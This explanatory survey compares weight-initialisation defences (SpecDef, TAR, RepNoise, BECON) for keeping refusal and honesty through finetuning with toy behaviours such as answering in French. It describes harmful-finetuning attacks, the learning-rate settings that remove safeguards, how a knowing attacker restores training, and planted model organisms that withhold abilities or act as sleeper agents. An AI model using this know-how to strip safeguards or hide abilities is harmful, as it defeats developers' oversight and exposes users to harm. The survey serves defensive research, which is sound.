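# Protecting refusal and honesty against finetuning through a model's starting weights, compared with toy behaviours

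## What it means to protect a behaviour through starting weights

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, and its weights, usually billions of numbers, determine how it does so. Developers set these numbers by training, which is how a model learns to answer questions, refuse to help with a poisoning, or admit that it doesn't know something. But anyone who has the weights can train them further, which may weaken or erase these behaviours, often unintentionally. One response is to prepare the weights in advance so that a chosen behaviour survives later training that the developer will not control and may never see.

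Researchers can try this most easily on toy behaviours, simple habits that a short script can check, such as always answering in French or mentioning cats. The behaviours people want to protect are safety behaviours, here mainly refusing harmful requests and being honest. It is unclear how well success with French predicts success with refusal. No published study seems to have tested the same protection method on a toy behaviour and a safety behaviour that are otherwise matched, so much of the comparison rests on experiments that differ in several ways.

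### Rounds of training

Training works by small corrections. The developer shows the model a batch of text and computes a *loss*, a number that grows as the model gives lower probability to the text it should have produced. The weights then move a short way in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the weights after $t$ steps, $L$ is the loss, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The rule begins from $\theta_0$, the *starting weights* of a training round, also called its initialisation. In a brand-new model, these are random. In every later round, they are the weights the previous round produced, so somebody has chosen them, even if they didn't consider the later round.

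Most models go through at least two rounds of training before release. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge general collection of text. In *post-training*, the developer uses much smaller, selected data to teach it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, either by imitating example answers or through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Some developers add a *midtraining* stage between the two, often using documents about how the model should behave. *Finetuning* is further training of the finished model on a smaller, more specific dataset, typically by someone other than the developer, such as a hospital using its own notes.

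Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, write this sequence as $\theta_{\text{pre}}$, $\theta_{\text{post}}$ and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$, each the starting point for the next. They kept the finetuning method fixed and varied only what came before it. Models that performed equally well after post-training forgot different amounts during finetuning. So two sets of starting weights can perform equally well before finetuning and still differ in how well they preserve a behaviour through it.

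The finetuner also chooses which numbers to train. *Full-weight finetuning* updates all the model's weights. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) freezes each original matrix $W$ and trains only a small addition to it, $W' = W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices whose shared inner dimension is the *rank*. For a 4096-by-4096 matrix, full-weight finetuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers and LoRA at rank 64 about half a million. LoRA leaves the starting weights unchanged, but the addition can still override the behaviour. Most evidence on safety defences comes from LoRA. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lists eleven defences that developers build in during safety training, and gives LoRA as the finetuning method for eight of them.

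### Initialisation methods

An *initialisation method* is any procedure that a developer applies before a later round of training, intended to make a behaviour survive that round. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) expresses nearly the same idea in symbols, as an intervention $\tau$ that acts on the model only at $t = 0$, before the first step of someone else's finetuning.

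Published methods fall roughly into three families. *Curvature shaping* changes how sharply the slope of the loss varies around the starting weights, so that training steps overshoot unless they are tiny. In *training against simulated finetuning*, a form of meta-learning, the developer repeatedly simulates a few steps of finetuning and adjusts the starting weights until such steps do less damage. *Earlier installation* puts examples of the behaviour, or documents about it, into pretraining or midtraining instead of leaving them all to the end of training. RepNoise, a 2024 defence that pushes the model's internal representation of harmful text towards random noise, doesn't fit neatly into any of the three.

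Safety researchers usually sort defences by when they act. Huang and colleagues use four stages: pretraining, alignment (the part of training that teaches safety), finetuning, and after finetuning. Initialisation methods belong to the first two. Defences in the finetuning stage change the finetuning itself, for instance by mixing safety examples into the user's data or freezing certain layers. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a benchmarking toolkit, also puts content filters in this stage. Defences after finetuning repair the damage, for instance by finding the weights most responsible for harmful output and setting them to zero.

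Which defences a developer can use depends on who runs the finetuning. A company that finetunes models for its customers can use all of them. If a company publishes its weights, whoever downloads them can skip the filter and leave out the safety examples, so the starting weights are the last thing the company controls. Protecting behaviour through the starting weights is also useful to a company that runs the finetuning itself because, as *Antibody* (2026) notes, the developer applies an alignment-stage defence once, before any finetuning, and doesn't have to repeat it for each customer.

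### Keeping a behaviour and blocking one

People use "protection" to mean either keeping a behaviour the model already has or stopping the model from learning a new one. The two aims are easy to confuse in the case of refusal, because a model that keeps refusing and a model that cannot learn to comply get the same score on a list of harmful requests.

Huang and colleagues distinguish forgetting alignment from learning harmful content by tracking two losses during harmful finetuning. The loss on safety examples rises as the model forgets what it learned in alignment, and the loss on harmful examples falls as it learns, or recovers, the harmful content. Some defences mainly target the forgetting and others the harmful content. Huang and colleagues would count a defence as successful if the model fits the harmful examples it is finetuned on but still refuses every other harmful request, or if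 it cannot fit harmful examples at all. They knew of no successful attempt at the first, selective outcome.

A method can block finetuning completely and still be useless for keeping a behaviour. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tested a curvature method called SpecDef on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. With SpecDef at a high enough setting, finetuning the model on hazardous biology doubled its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, within about a dozen steps at every learning rate they tried. They reasonably count this collapse as a success, because they want to stop people from training models for weapons work. But a shop that finetunes a customer-service model on its returns policy, and wants the model to go on refusing, would end up with no usable model. Much of the evidence on safety comes from blocking experiments like this one, whereas experiments on toy behaviours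 mostly test keeping.

The later training also varies. *Benign finetuning* uses ordinary data and isn't meant to remove any behaviour, while *harmful finetuning* aims to make the model produce harmful output. Huang and colleagues distinguish them by the percentage $p$ of harmful examples in the data, with benign finetuning at $p = 0$. This percentage doesn't always match the user's intent. A user may upload harmful examples without noticing them, and some attacks use only innocent examples, chosen from an ordinary dataset because they push the weights in nearly the same direction as harmful ones would. Ordinary finetuning can also weaken refusal when no one is attacking the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) attributes this to an objective that rewards doing the task and ignores safety.

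For anyone preparing starting weights, the practical difference between ordinary finetuning and an attack is who picks the settings. An ordinary customer trains until the task works and stops. An attacker tries other learning rates and optimisers, and keeps training for as long as it takes. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) points out that the attacker alone controls the finetuning budget.

### Four criteria for a defence

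*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) sets out four conditions that a defence against harmful finetuning should meet. Here $M_t$ is the undefended model after $t$ steps of finetuning, and $M^*_t$ is the defended model after the same number of steps.

*Resistance* limits how harmful the model's outputs can become. Let $f$ score how harmful a model's output is, and let $\phi$ be the highest score the defender will accept. Under strong resistance, $f(M^*_t) \le \phi$ for every number of training steps $t$. Under weak resistance, the model eventually exceeds the limit, but only after more steps than the attacker can run. The condition covers both learning a new harmful task and removing existing safeguards, so a resistance score alone does not distinguish blocking new harmful behaviour from keeping existing safeguards.

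*Stability* means that the defence does not harm the model's general ability before any finetuning, so $g(M^*_0) \approx g(M_0)$, where $g$ measures general ability. *Generalisation* means that a defence built with one set of harmful examples also works against attacks that use others. Rosati and colleagues suggest testing this by leaving a whole category, such as animal abuse, out of the data used to build the defence and then attacking with that category. A harder test is to build the defence on toxic text and attack with harmful question-answering.

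*Trainability* means that the defended model still learns harmless tasks, to about the same level and in about the same number of steps as the undefended one. Rosati and colleagues treat this condition as optional, because a model that nobody can train is still protected, but they warn that people with harmless purposes would then have a reason to remove the defence. Trainability can hardly be optional when the goal is to keep a behaviour through benign finetuning, because the finetuning has to work too. SpecDef slows training on all data alike, so at its effective settings it does not meet this condition.

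The four conditions fit a toy behaviour equally well if $f$ is changed to measure, for example, how often the model fails to answer in French. Huang and colleagues use "stability" for performance on the user's own task after finetuning, which is closer to what Rosati and colleagues call trainability.

### Measuring retention

*Retention* is the share of a trained behaviour that remains after later training:

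$$R = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{p_{\text{installed}} - p_{\text{before}}}$$

The three rates are how often the model shows the behaviour after finetuning, before a developer installed the behaviour, and right after the developer installed it. Suppose a model answers in French 5% of the time at first, 95% after a developer trains it to, and 50% after finetuning on something else. Then $R = (50 - 5)/(95 - 5) = 45/90$, or 50%.

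Subtracting the original rate makes little difference for French but can make a large difference for refusal, because a model may already refuse often before it is trained to. In an invented example, a model refuses 60% of requests before safety training, 90% after it, and 75% after finetuning. Retention is again 50%, although the model still refuses five-sixths as often as it did after safety training. Because the first two rates are close together, retention is also more sensitive to noise. An error of three percentage points in the final rate shifts retention by ten points here, compared with about three in the French example. If finetuning leaves the model refusing less often than it did originally, retention is negative.

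The closest published figures come from de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They took two released versions of the model Qwen3-32B, one aligned by finetuning alone and one with midtraining first, and trained both further on harmless examples. They tracked how often each misbehaved out of self-interest in staged scenarios. (A lower rate is better here, but the formula still works because both differences switch sign.) At its worst point, the version without midtraining had lost 88% of the gap between its installed and original rates, and the midtrained version 39%, so they retained 12% and 61%. Each figure comes from a single run. Scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, recovered during the same training, so a general decline in ability does not explain the loss.

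A retention figure is hard to interpret without the finetuning settings, because the finetuner can get almost any value by changing them. At a learning rate near zero, the weights barely change and retention is 100%. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues show how abruptly results change at higher learning rates. They counted the steps that Llama-3.1-8B models needed to reach 60% on a test of hazardous biology knowledge, with and without two defences: RepNoise, and TAR, which trains against simulated finetuning.

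| Learning rate | No defence | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 93 | not reached in 510 | not reached in 510 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 30 | 40 | 126 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 30 | 66 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 33 | 66 |

RepNoise looks like a solid defence at the lowest learning rate, but at five times that rate it delays learning by ten steps. This experiment measures blocking (how many steps it takes to learn something) and not retention, but there is no obvious reason why a retention figure would be less sensitive to the learning rate. The same caution applies to tests of trainability. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, reports that protected models can still learn from economics texts with the safeguard in place, but that test used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, towards the low end of the table.

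The number of steps matters in the same way. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a model deliberately trained to withhold a solution that it knows. Under one kind of unrelated training it went on withholding for 64 steps, giving the solution at most 3% of the time. That is four times the dose in the paper's standard protocol, and a test that stopped at the standard dose could not have told this model from one that gave way just afterwards. (The paper uses "retention" in another sense, for whether the model still has the ability it hides.)

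A test of whether a behaviour survives finetuning also has to check that the model still works and that it learned the new task. The Alignment Forum post *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* points out that anyone can drive a trained behaviour to 0% by destroying the model, so its experiments count a behaviour as removed only if the model stays useful on tests of general knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics. The opposite mistake is to credit the starting weights with high retention when the model learned little from the finetuning. Feng and colleagues guard against that by sweeping the learning rate and plotting the loss on the old behaviour against the loss on the new task, so that a method comes out ahead only if it keeps more of the old behaviour for the same amount of new learning.

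## Six ways a safety behaviour differs from a toy behaviour

Refusing harmful requests differs, or may differ, from always answering in French in six ways: which prompts trigger the behaviour, whether ordinary data pushes against it, what form the output takes, what underlying ability remains, how often it is allowed to fail, and whether anyone is trying to remove it. Each difference is a reason to expect more retention or less, and some are reasons for both.

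### The trigger

Answering in French applies to every prompt, while refusal applies only to a rare kind. If a shop finetunes a model on ten thousand customer questions about returns, all ten thousand are relevant to answering in French and probably none to refusal.

A little calculus shows why this matters. Let $L_b$ be the loss on examples of the protected behaviour and $L_f$ the loss on the finetuning data. One small step of finetuning changes $L_b$ by approximately

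$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_b \cdot \nabla L_f$$

The dot product is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, negative when they point in opposite directions, and near zero when they are nearly perpendicular. If it is negative, $L_b$ rises and the model starts to lose the behaviour.

For French, both losses come from ordinary prompts, so the product is probably large, whether positive or negative. For refusal, one loss comes from requests for poisons and the other from questions about returns, so the product may be close to zero. That predicts good retention, because each step of training on the shop's data would barely change a behaviour with such a rare trigger. But the rare trigger might also let refusal erode slowly, because small negative products add up over thousands of steps and the shop's data has no harmful requests to correct the drift. A dataset in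 French, by contrast, would reinforce the French habit at every step.

Shielding can fail. The LessWrong post *Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs* (LRs are learning rates) describes finetuning a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model whose prompt told it to mention elephants if a flag was 0 and cats otherwise. The flag was 0 in every training prompt. At high learning rates, the model also began mentioning elephants when the flag was 1. This happened much less at lower rates. However, the two kinds of prompt differed by only one digit, whereas a request for poison looks nothing like a question about returns, so I expect refusal to be better shielded than the cat behaviour was.

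Finetuning on narrowly harmful data can make a model give villainous answers in unrelated settings, and *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that this general solution is more stable and more efficient than the narrow one the data called for. By analogy, finetuning on helpful data could weaken refusal, because "answer everything" may be a simpler rule than "answer everything except a rare kind of request" and the data fits both equally well. This is a guess, since the experiments tested misalignment, not refusal.

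### Opposition from ordinary data

Finetuning data opposes the French behaviour only if it is in another language. Opposition to refusal is more widespread, because nearly every helpful dataset consists of requests followed by compliance. In the formula, the sign of the product for French depends on the language of the finetuning data, while for refusal the product is probably slightly negative whatever the dataset.

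A model that answers in French should keep doing so after finetuning on French text and stop after finetuning on English text, whereas refusal should weaken slightly under almost any finetuning. The obvious toy test, which trains a French-speaking model on English answers, is harsher on French than benign finetuning is on refusal, because every example contradicts the protected behaviour.

The evidence that harmless data weakens refusal is mixed. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, cite earlier work in which it did. But *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, which studies models retrained to comply with every request, reports results that point the other way. When its control runs replaced the compliance examples with the same amount of benign data, harmful compliance stayed low. In another experiment,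 models fresh from pretraining were trained on harmless mathematics conversations alone. They learned to follow instructions on other topics too, but some of them often refused harmful requests, so learning to comply in one area evidently doesn't always extend to those.

### The form of the output

Answering in French is a fixed pattern that shows in every word and doesn't depend on the question. Refusal requires the model to judge the request first. It should tell a parent who is childproofing a kitchen which household chemicals are dangerous together, but perhaps not someone who hints at poisoning a flatmate. Honesty depends on content even more, because whether an answer is honest depends on what the model believes.

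A toy behaviour that follows a fixed pattern should survive or fail finetuning more or less as a whole, but a safety behaviour that depends on judgement can fail in parts. After finetuning, a model might still refuse blatantly harmful requests but answer ambiguous ones, or it might begin refusing requests it used to answer. The average refusal rate could be the same in both cases.

A fixed pattern may also be easier to remove because of how a developer installs it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that finetuning on a narrow dataset leaves constant biases in a model's activations, the internal signals it computes while processing text. The paper attributes these biases to a concept that all the training samples share. Removing the biases made the model worse on its finetuning data and better on unrelated data. Varying the samples so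 they no longer shared a concept mostly prevented the biases.

Training on uniformly French answers seems likely to give a model a simple bias toward French, which later finetuning in English could cancel with an equally simple shift the other way. Refusal depends on a judgement that varies with the request, so there is no single bias to cancel. By this argument, refusal should last longer than French under equally strong opposition. However, the French bias might also be easier to defend, because there is only one thing to protect.

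### The ability left underneath

The two behaviours are alike in that training has suppressed an ability without deleting it. A model that always answers in French can still write English, and a model that refuses to explain a poisoning usually still has the relevant chemistry knowledge. Finetuning can undo either behaviour without teaching the model anything new, so both can probably disappear quickly.

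Experiments on other suppressed abilities support this. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites work on password-locked models, which developers train to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. Finetuning these models to memorise weak answers, worse than those they give with the password, can restore strong performance. In the learning-rate experiments, training at high rates often lowered the Qwen model's scores on olympiad problems and instruction following, but further training on as few as 40 good answers often recovered most of the loss. The post concludes that the harsh training had suppressed these skills shallowly.

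French is a fair stand-in on this point, except that a developer can try to leave hazardous knowledge out of a model, so that losing the refusal exposes less. The equivalent for French would be to leave out English, which would make the model useless to most customers.

### The standard of success

Suppose a model behaves as intended 99% of the time after finetuning. For French that is an excellent result. For refusal, consider someone who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer. The chance of at least one success is

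$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{100} = 1 - 0.366 \approx 63\%$$

At a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts is 9.5%. Keeping that chance to 1% requires a failure rate of about 0.01%. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, an evaluator would need to run about 30,000 prompts without a single failure.

Real attempts aren't independent. If the 1% average comes from a few requests that always succeed and many that never do, repeating a failed request is pointless. But people also learn from failed attempts and rephrase, which can make later attempts more likely to succeed. So 63% is a reference point, and the true figure could be much higher or lower.

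Retention as a percentage hides this difference almost completely. For example, a hypothetical model refuses 60% of harmful requests before safety training, 99.9% after it, and 99% after finetuning. Retention is $(99 - 60)/(99.9 - 60)$, or 97.7%, even though the failure rate has grown tenfold and the chance of at least one harmful answer in 100 attempts has risen from 9.5% to 63%.

Toy experiments rarely need such precision. The learning-rate post counts the steps until a behaviour's rate falls to 50%. This is a sensible way to compare training settings, but it misses the losses that matter most for refusal. A method could score very well on this measure and still leave a refusal behaviour that a persistent user can get past in an afternoon.

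### Whether anyone is trying to remove it

Harmful finetuning often targets refusal, whereas no one has much reason to work hard at removing a toy behaviour such as speaking French. A toy experiment usually measures retention under one reasonable group of finetuning settings. For a safety behaviour, the relevant figure is the lowest retention under any settings an attacker has the resources to try, which can only be equal or lower.

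The gap can be large even for a toy behaviour. Suppose that finetuning at a high learning rate removes a behaviour in 100 steps. If removal time simply scaled with the rate, a tenth of that rate would take about 1,000 steps. In the learning-rate experiments, which compared rates between 6 and 30 times apart, the equivalent of 6,000 steps could fail to remove the behaviour, and in some settings so could the equivalent of 50,000. An experimenter who used only the standard rate would have called these behaviours durable, even though raising the rate tenfold would have removed them quickly. The higher rate would also have damaged the model's abilities somewhat, but a little extra training could often repair much of that damage.

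The post recommends that researchers try rates about ten times the standard one before they call a planted behaviour robust. Adversarial testing therefore isn't really specific to refusal, since researchers can also run it on a toy behaviour such as French. But they mostly have no reason to, so a high retention score from a non-adversarial test of French predicts little about refusal under attack. This difference doesn't apply to benign finetuning.

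### Toy behaviours as stand-ins

Toy behaviours are easier and cheaper to measure than safety behaviours, which makes it practical to run many comparisons. A script can recognise French, but scoring refusals takes a set of harmful requests and a judge to decide whether each answer really helped. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 small models with planted habits such as a preference for Italian food, then trained 96 more to imitate them. Few groups would have the resources to train that many models and run a full safety evaluation on each.

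These are *model organisms*, models that researchers train to show a known behaviour so they can test methods on it. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 post from researchers at Anthropic, made the original argument for them. An experimenter can't easily tell whether a countermeasure worked on a model that is good at deception. Planting the deception helps because the experimenter then knows the right answer in advance. The post treats realism as a matter of degree. The least realistic demonstrations show only that a behaviour is possible, while the most realistic, in which the behaviour appears despite training meant to discourage it, are evidence of how likely it is in practice.

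Toy behaviours can also help rule out methods. A method that can't preserve French seems unlikely to preserve a behaviour with a subtler form and a stricter standard. I think this is mostly right, but French isn't always the easier case. When the finetuning data is in English, every example contradicts French. A method that loses French this way might still keep refusal through ten thousand questions about returns, because those questions don't contradict refusal.

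We can infer success on the real behaviour from success on a stand-in only if the stand-in is harder. *Three types of model organism* calls such stand-ins worst-case organisms. If a safety technique works on a model built to be harder to fix than the real one, it should work on the real one. A commenter objected that a model organism can show that a failure exists but never that no failure exists. The author replied that the method requires good reason to believe the organism is strictly harder, not just hope that it is. French is harder than refusal in one respect (direct opposition) but easier in at least two (the standard of success and the absence of an attacker), so success with French isn't enough to infer success with refusal.

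Other researchers doubt that planted behaviours resemble natural ones closely enough for either inference. Redwood Research points out that misbehaviour is sometimes very easy to remove from model organisms. Ordinary training made some smaller *sleeper agents*, models trained to misbehave when given a particular cue, stop responding to that cue. Redwood worries that such organisms are "shallow", so fixing them is little evidence that the same methods would work on more deeply ingrained misbehaviour. If planted habits are unusually fragile, tests on French will also make protection look harder than it is for a refusal behaviour that took a developer months to instil. Redwood proposes working on deeply ingrained behaviours instead, such as the harmlessness training of existing models.

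Szablewski and colleagues give a more specific reason for doubt. They planted the same habit by up to seven training methods and adjusted the runs until the models showed it at similar rates, mostly within six percentage points of a reference model. Tools for reading a model's internals still detected the habit much more easily in some models than in others. It was often harder to detect when it had been mixed into one of the model's original training stages instead of added afterwards. The study measured detection, not retention, but the forgetting that Feng and colleagues measured also depended on a model's earlier training. A retention result for French may therefore apply only to the way the French was installed.

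*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an Alignment Forum post, holds toy models and model organisms to a higher standard than ordinary models, because it is too easy to end up studying quirks that don't generalise. By its standard, a proxy task is good if success on it would make you believe you had made progress on the real goal. The post gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which would score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception.

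Biologists have argued over similar questions for longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) describes a growing philosophical literature on how one organism can represent others and what justifies choosing it. *On Model Organisms*, a LessWrong post, argues that AI researchers have borrowed the wrong term. When results in mice carry over to humans, it is because the two species share an ancestor and develop along similar pathways. Models with planted behaviours are closer to mice that scientists have bred or altered to get a disease. Such mice often develop cancer while young and otherwise healthy, whereas human patients are often old with weak immune systems, and the two diseases may have little in common beyond their symptoms.

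French and refusal can be stored in the same weights, and the same update rule changes both. This is a decent reason to expect the effects of learning rate or number of steps to carry over from one to the other, but a weaker reason to expect the same retention score.

### Whether refusal is simple too

All this assumes that refusal is the more complicated behaviour, and it may not be. A model could learn to recognise a dangerous-sounding request and produce a stock apology, which isn't obviously more complicated than writing in French. A commenter on the helpful-only study called refusal "mostly a surface-level learned response". The evidence was that several models retrained to comply with everything still expressed regret when users asked about their harmful answers. Some also still refused certain requests.

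The regret suggests to me that the retraining removed the refusals but left some of the disposition they were supposed to express. If so, French may be quite a good stand-in for refusal in the narrow sense of the stock apology, but a poor one for the broader harmlessness that developers want to protect. A model could keep one and lose the other, and testing it on a list of harmful requests would measure only the apology.

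Even a very simple refusal would differ from French in other ways. A model could be trained to say "I can't help with that" whenever someone asks about cheese. The form would be as fixed as any toy behaviour's, and a script could score it. But questions about cheese are rare, and ordinary helpful data trains the model to comply with almost every other request, so retention of this behaviour might resemble that of a real refusal more than that of French.

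## What theory says about weights that resist change

Finetuning changes a model's behaviour by changing its weights. To protect a behaviour, a developer can try to make the weights hard to change, or let them change but make that behaviour insensitive to the changes. These two approaches involve different mathematics and call for nearly opposite starting weights.

### Steep directions slow all training

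Take a model with only two weights and the loss

$$L(w_1, w_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1000\,w_1^2 + w_2^2\right)$$

The best value of both weights is zero. The curvature is 1000 along $w_1$ and 1 along $w_2$, and one training step at learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$w_1 \leftarrow (1 - 1000\eta)\,w_1, \qquad w_2 \leftarrow (1 - \eta)\,w_2$$

The steep weight $w_1$ approaches zero only if the learning rate is below 0.002. At 0.003, every step multiplies it by −2, so after ten steps it is 1,024 times as far from zero as when it started. At 0.001, $w_1$ reaches zero in one step, but the error in $w_2$ shrinks by only 0.1% per step and takes about 693 steps to halve. If both curvatures were 1, a learning rate of 1 would finish training in a single step. One steep direction slows training in every other direction because all the weights share a learning rate.

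In a real model, the curvatures come from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Rosati and colleagues start from two standard results about training time. Let $S$ be the smoothness constant, which is at least as large as the largest curvature, and let $d$ be the distance from the starting weights to the point where training settles. Ordinary gradient descent brings the length of the gradient below $\epsilon$ within

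$$k = \frac{S^2 d^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

steps. If the loss is bowl-shaped, Nesterov's accelerated method, which has the best possible rate for a method that uses only gradients, gets within $\epsilon$ of the lowest loss in

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{2 S d^2}{\epsilon}} - 1$$

steps. Doubling $S$ quadruples the bound for gradient descent and raises the bound for Nesterov's method by about 40%. Both formulas give a number of steps that is always enough, so a large value doesn't prove that training will be slow.

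Rosati and colleagues consider three ways to make these numbers larger: bad minima, distance and curvature. A bad minimum is a point that gradient descent can't leave, even though the loss there is too high for the model to be useful. Such minima are rare in deep networks, finding one is computationally intractable, and random noise during training can move the weights out of it. Increasing the distance $d$ doesn't work well either, because pretrained weights already lie close to good solutions for most tasks. Earlier methods that tried to push them away had little effect. The remaining option is to raise the curvature, which a defender can do almost without limit.

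### How SpecDef raises curvature

SpecDef, short for spectral deformation, raises the curvature while leaving the model's answers unchanged. It relies on the fact that a network's Hessian contains products of the network's own weight matrices. In a three-layer network, for example, the second derivatives that mix the first and third layers include the second layer's matrix as a factor. Rosati and colleagues prove that stretching this matrix raises a lower bound on the largest curvature, as long as the neighbouring factors are suitably aligned with it. The procedure has four steps:

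1. Choose a few layers. The main experiments used five, picked at random.
2. Decompose each chosen matrix as $W = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ act as rotations and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, which measure how strongly $W$ stretches its input in each direction.
3. Multiply the largest few singular values by a number $\alpha$ to get $\tilde\Sigma$, and rebuild the matrix as $W' = U\tilde\Sigma V^\top$.
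4. Insert a compensating layer $C = U\Sigma\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^\top$ straight after it, so that $CW' = W$.

Suppose $W$ is diag(2, 1), the matrix that doubles the first number it receives and leaves the second unchanged. Multiplying the larger singular value by $\alpha = 1000$ gives $W'$ = diag(2000, 1), and $C$ is diag(0.001, 1). The original $W$ turns the input (1, 1) into (2, 1). In the modified model, $W'$ turns the same input into (2000, 1), and $C$ then turns that into (2, 1), so someone who only uses the model sees no difference.

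$C$ responds differently to training than the original matrix does. In the original matrix, raising the 2 by 0.001 raises the first output by 0.001. In $C$, raising the 0.001 by the same amount doubles the first output, from 2 to 4. With the loss $\tfrac12(\text{output} - \text{target})^2$, the curvature along that entry is $2000^2$, or four million, compared with 1 along the original entry. The largest stable learning rate therefore falls from 2 to 0.0000005.

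Rosati and colleagues choose $\alpha$ by finding the smallest learning rate at which updates still have any effect. Many language models learn nothing below about $10^{-6}$, so an $\alpha$ of about a million should leave no learning rate that is both stable and useful. Smaller values of $\alpha$ often sufficed. Applying the method to ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, takes less than 15 seconds.

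Even with $\alpha$ at a billion, the model's scores on general benchmarks moved by no more than a point. To test harmful finetuning, Rosati and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on BeaverTails, a dataset with examples of unsafe answers, and counted the steps until 60% of outputs were harmful. The unprotected model took between 40 and 293 steps, depending on the learning rate. With $\alpha$ at a million, every run collapsed within ten steps. Optimisers that adapt to curvature didn't overcome the defence either. Even with Muon, the best of them, training collapsed once $\alpha$ reached 100,000.

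However, raising $\alpha$ too little can speed training up. In a test of relearning hazardous biology, Muon at one learning rate took an average of 316 steps on the unmodified model and 140 with $\alpha$ at 1,000, although individual runs varied widely. Stretching the matrices makes the gradients larger, which can speed up training if the steps remain stable. Rosati and colleagues intend SpecDef only for values of $\alpha$ high enough to make training diverge.

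Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who understands a defence of this kind can restore fast training, with effort that grows linearly with model size. This result applies to a broad class of methods that slow convergence, so the researchers recommend such methods against accidental damage but not against a capable attacker.

### Why this protection is blind to content

SpecDef alters a model's weight matrices without using examples of any behaviour, and every prompt passes through the altered layers, whether it is about poison, French or returns policies. Rosati and colleagues call this a limitation, writing that the method "prevents training on all distributions". They suggest that later work could tie particular singular values to particular kinds of data.

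Slowing all training equally does very little to preserve a behaviour. If a defence made training exactly ten times slower, a customer could train for ten times as long, and the model would learn just as much about returns and lose just as much refusal as an undefended one. On Feng and colleagues' plots of forgetting against new learning, the two models would lie on the same curve.

The theory therefore predicts no particular difference between a toy behaviour and a safety behaviour under SpecDef. If the learning rate is small enough to be stable, neither behaviour changes much and the model doesn't learn the customer's task. At a larger rate, the model collapses and loses both behaviours. A test on French would predict the result for refusal well, but only because the method protects neither behaviour specifically.

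### Plateaus and the harmful loss

Another approach is to make only the harmful loss hard to reduce. It uses the condition number, $\kappa$, which is the largest curvature divided by the smallest and equals 1000 in the two-weight example. When every curvature is positive, by a classical result, the squared distance to the minimum after $t$ steps is at most $(1 - 1/\kappa)^t$ times its starting value. If $\kappa$ is huge, this bound shrinks very slowly. Earlier researchers tested this kind of "immunisation" on linear and vision models.

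Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, object that the result is only an upper limit. Progress can be much faster. If $w_1$ starts at 1 and $w_2$ at 0 in the two-weight example, the condition number is still 1000, but training at a learning rate of 0.001 finishes in one step because all the error lies in the steep direction.

To guarantee slow progress, one needs a limit from below. Let $G_t$ be how far the harmful loss is above its minimum after $t$ steps, and let $\sigma_{\min}$ be the smallest curvature. For small learning rates, Nguyen and colleagues derive

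$$G_{t+1} \ge \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{t+1} G_0 \;-\; \frac{\eta}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\sigma_{\min}\eta}{2}\right)\sum_i \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{t-i}\lVert\nabla L(\theta_i)\rVert^2$$

where the sum runs over the training steps. The harmful loss stays high if $\kappa$ is large and the gradients along the way are small, so the model should start on a *plateau*, a region where the harmful loss is high but nearly level.

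Small gradients usually mean that training is almost finished. Under the assumptions of the proof, the loss can exceed its minimum by at most $\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2 / (2\sigma_{\min})$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest curvature. For a gradient of length 1, this bound is 0.5 if the smallest curvature is 1, and 5,000 if it is 0.0001. The loss can therefore stay high while gradients are small only if some direction is extremely flat, which is also one way to get a large condition number. The proof assumes positive curvature in every direction and gradients computed on the whole dataset. Language-model training generally satisfies neither condition, so the evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

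Their algorithm, BECON, trains a model on refusals with two additional objectives. To create the plateau, it simulates one small step of harmful training and penalises the resulting fall in the harmful loss. To raise the condition number, it splits a batch of harmful examples into smaller groups, computes a gradient for each, and pushes the lengths of the longest and shortest gradients further apart. These lengths stand in for the largest and smallest curvatures, which take more compute to calculate. The two objectives partly conflict, because the first favours short gradients on harmful data and the second makes the longest one longer.

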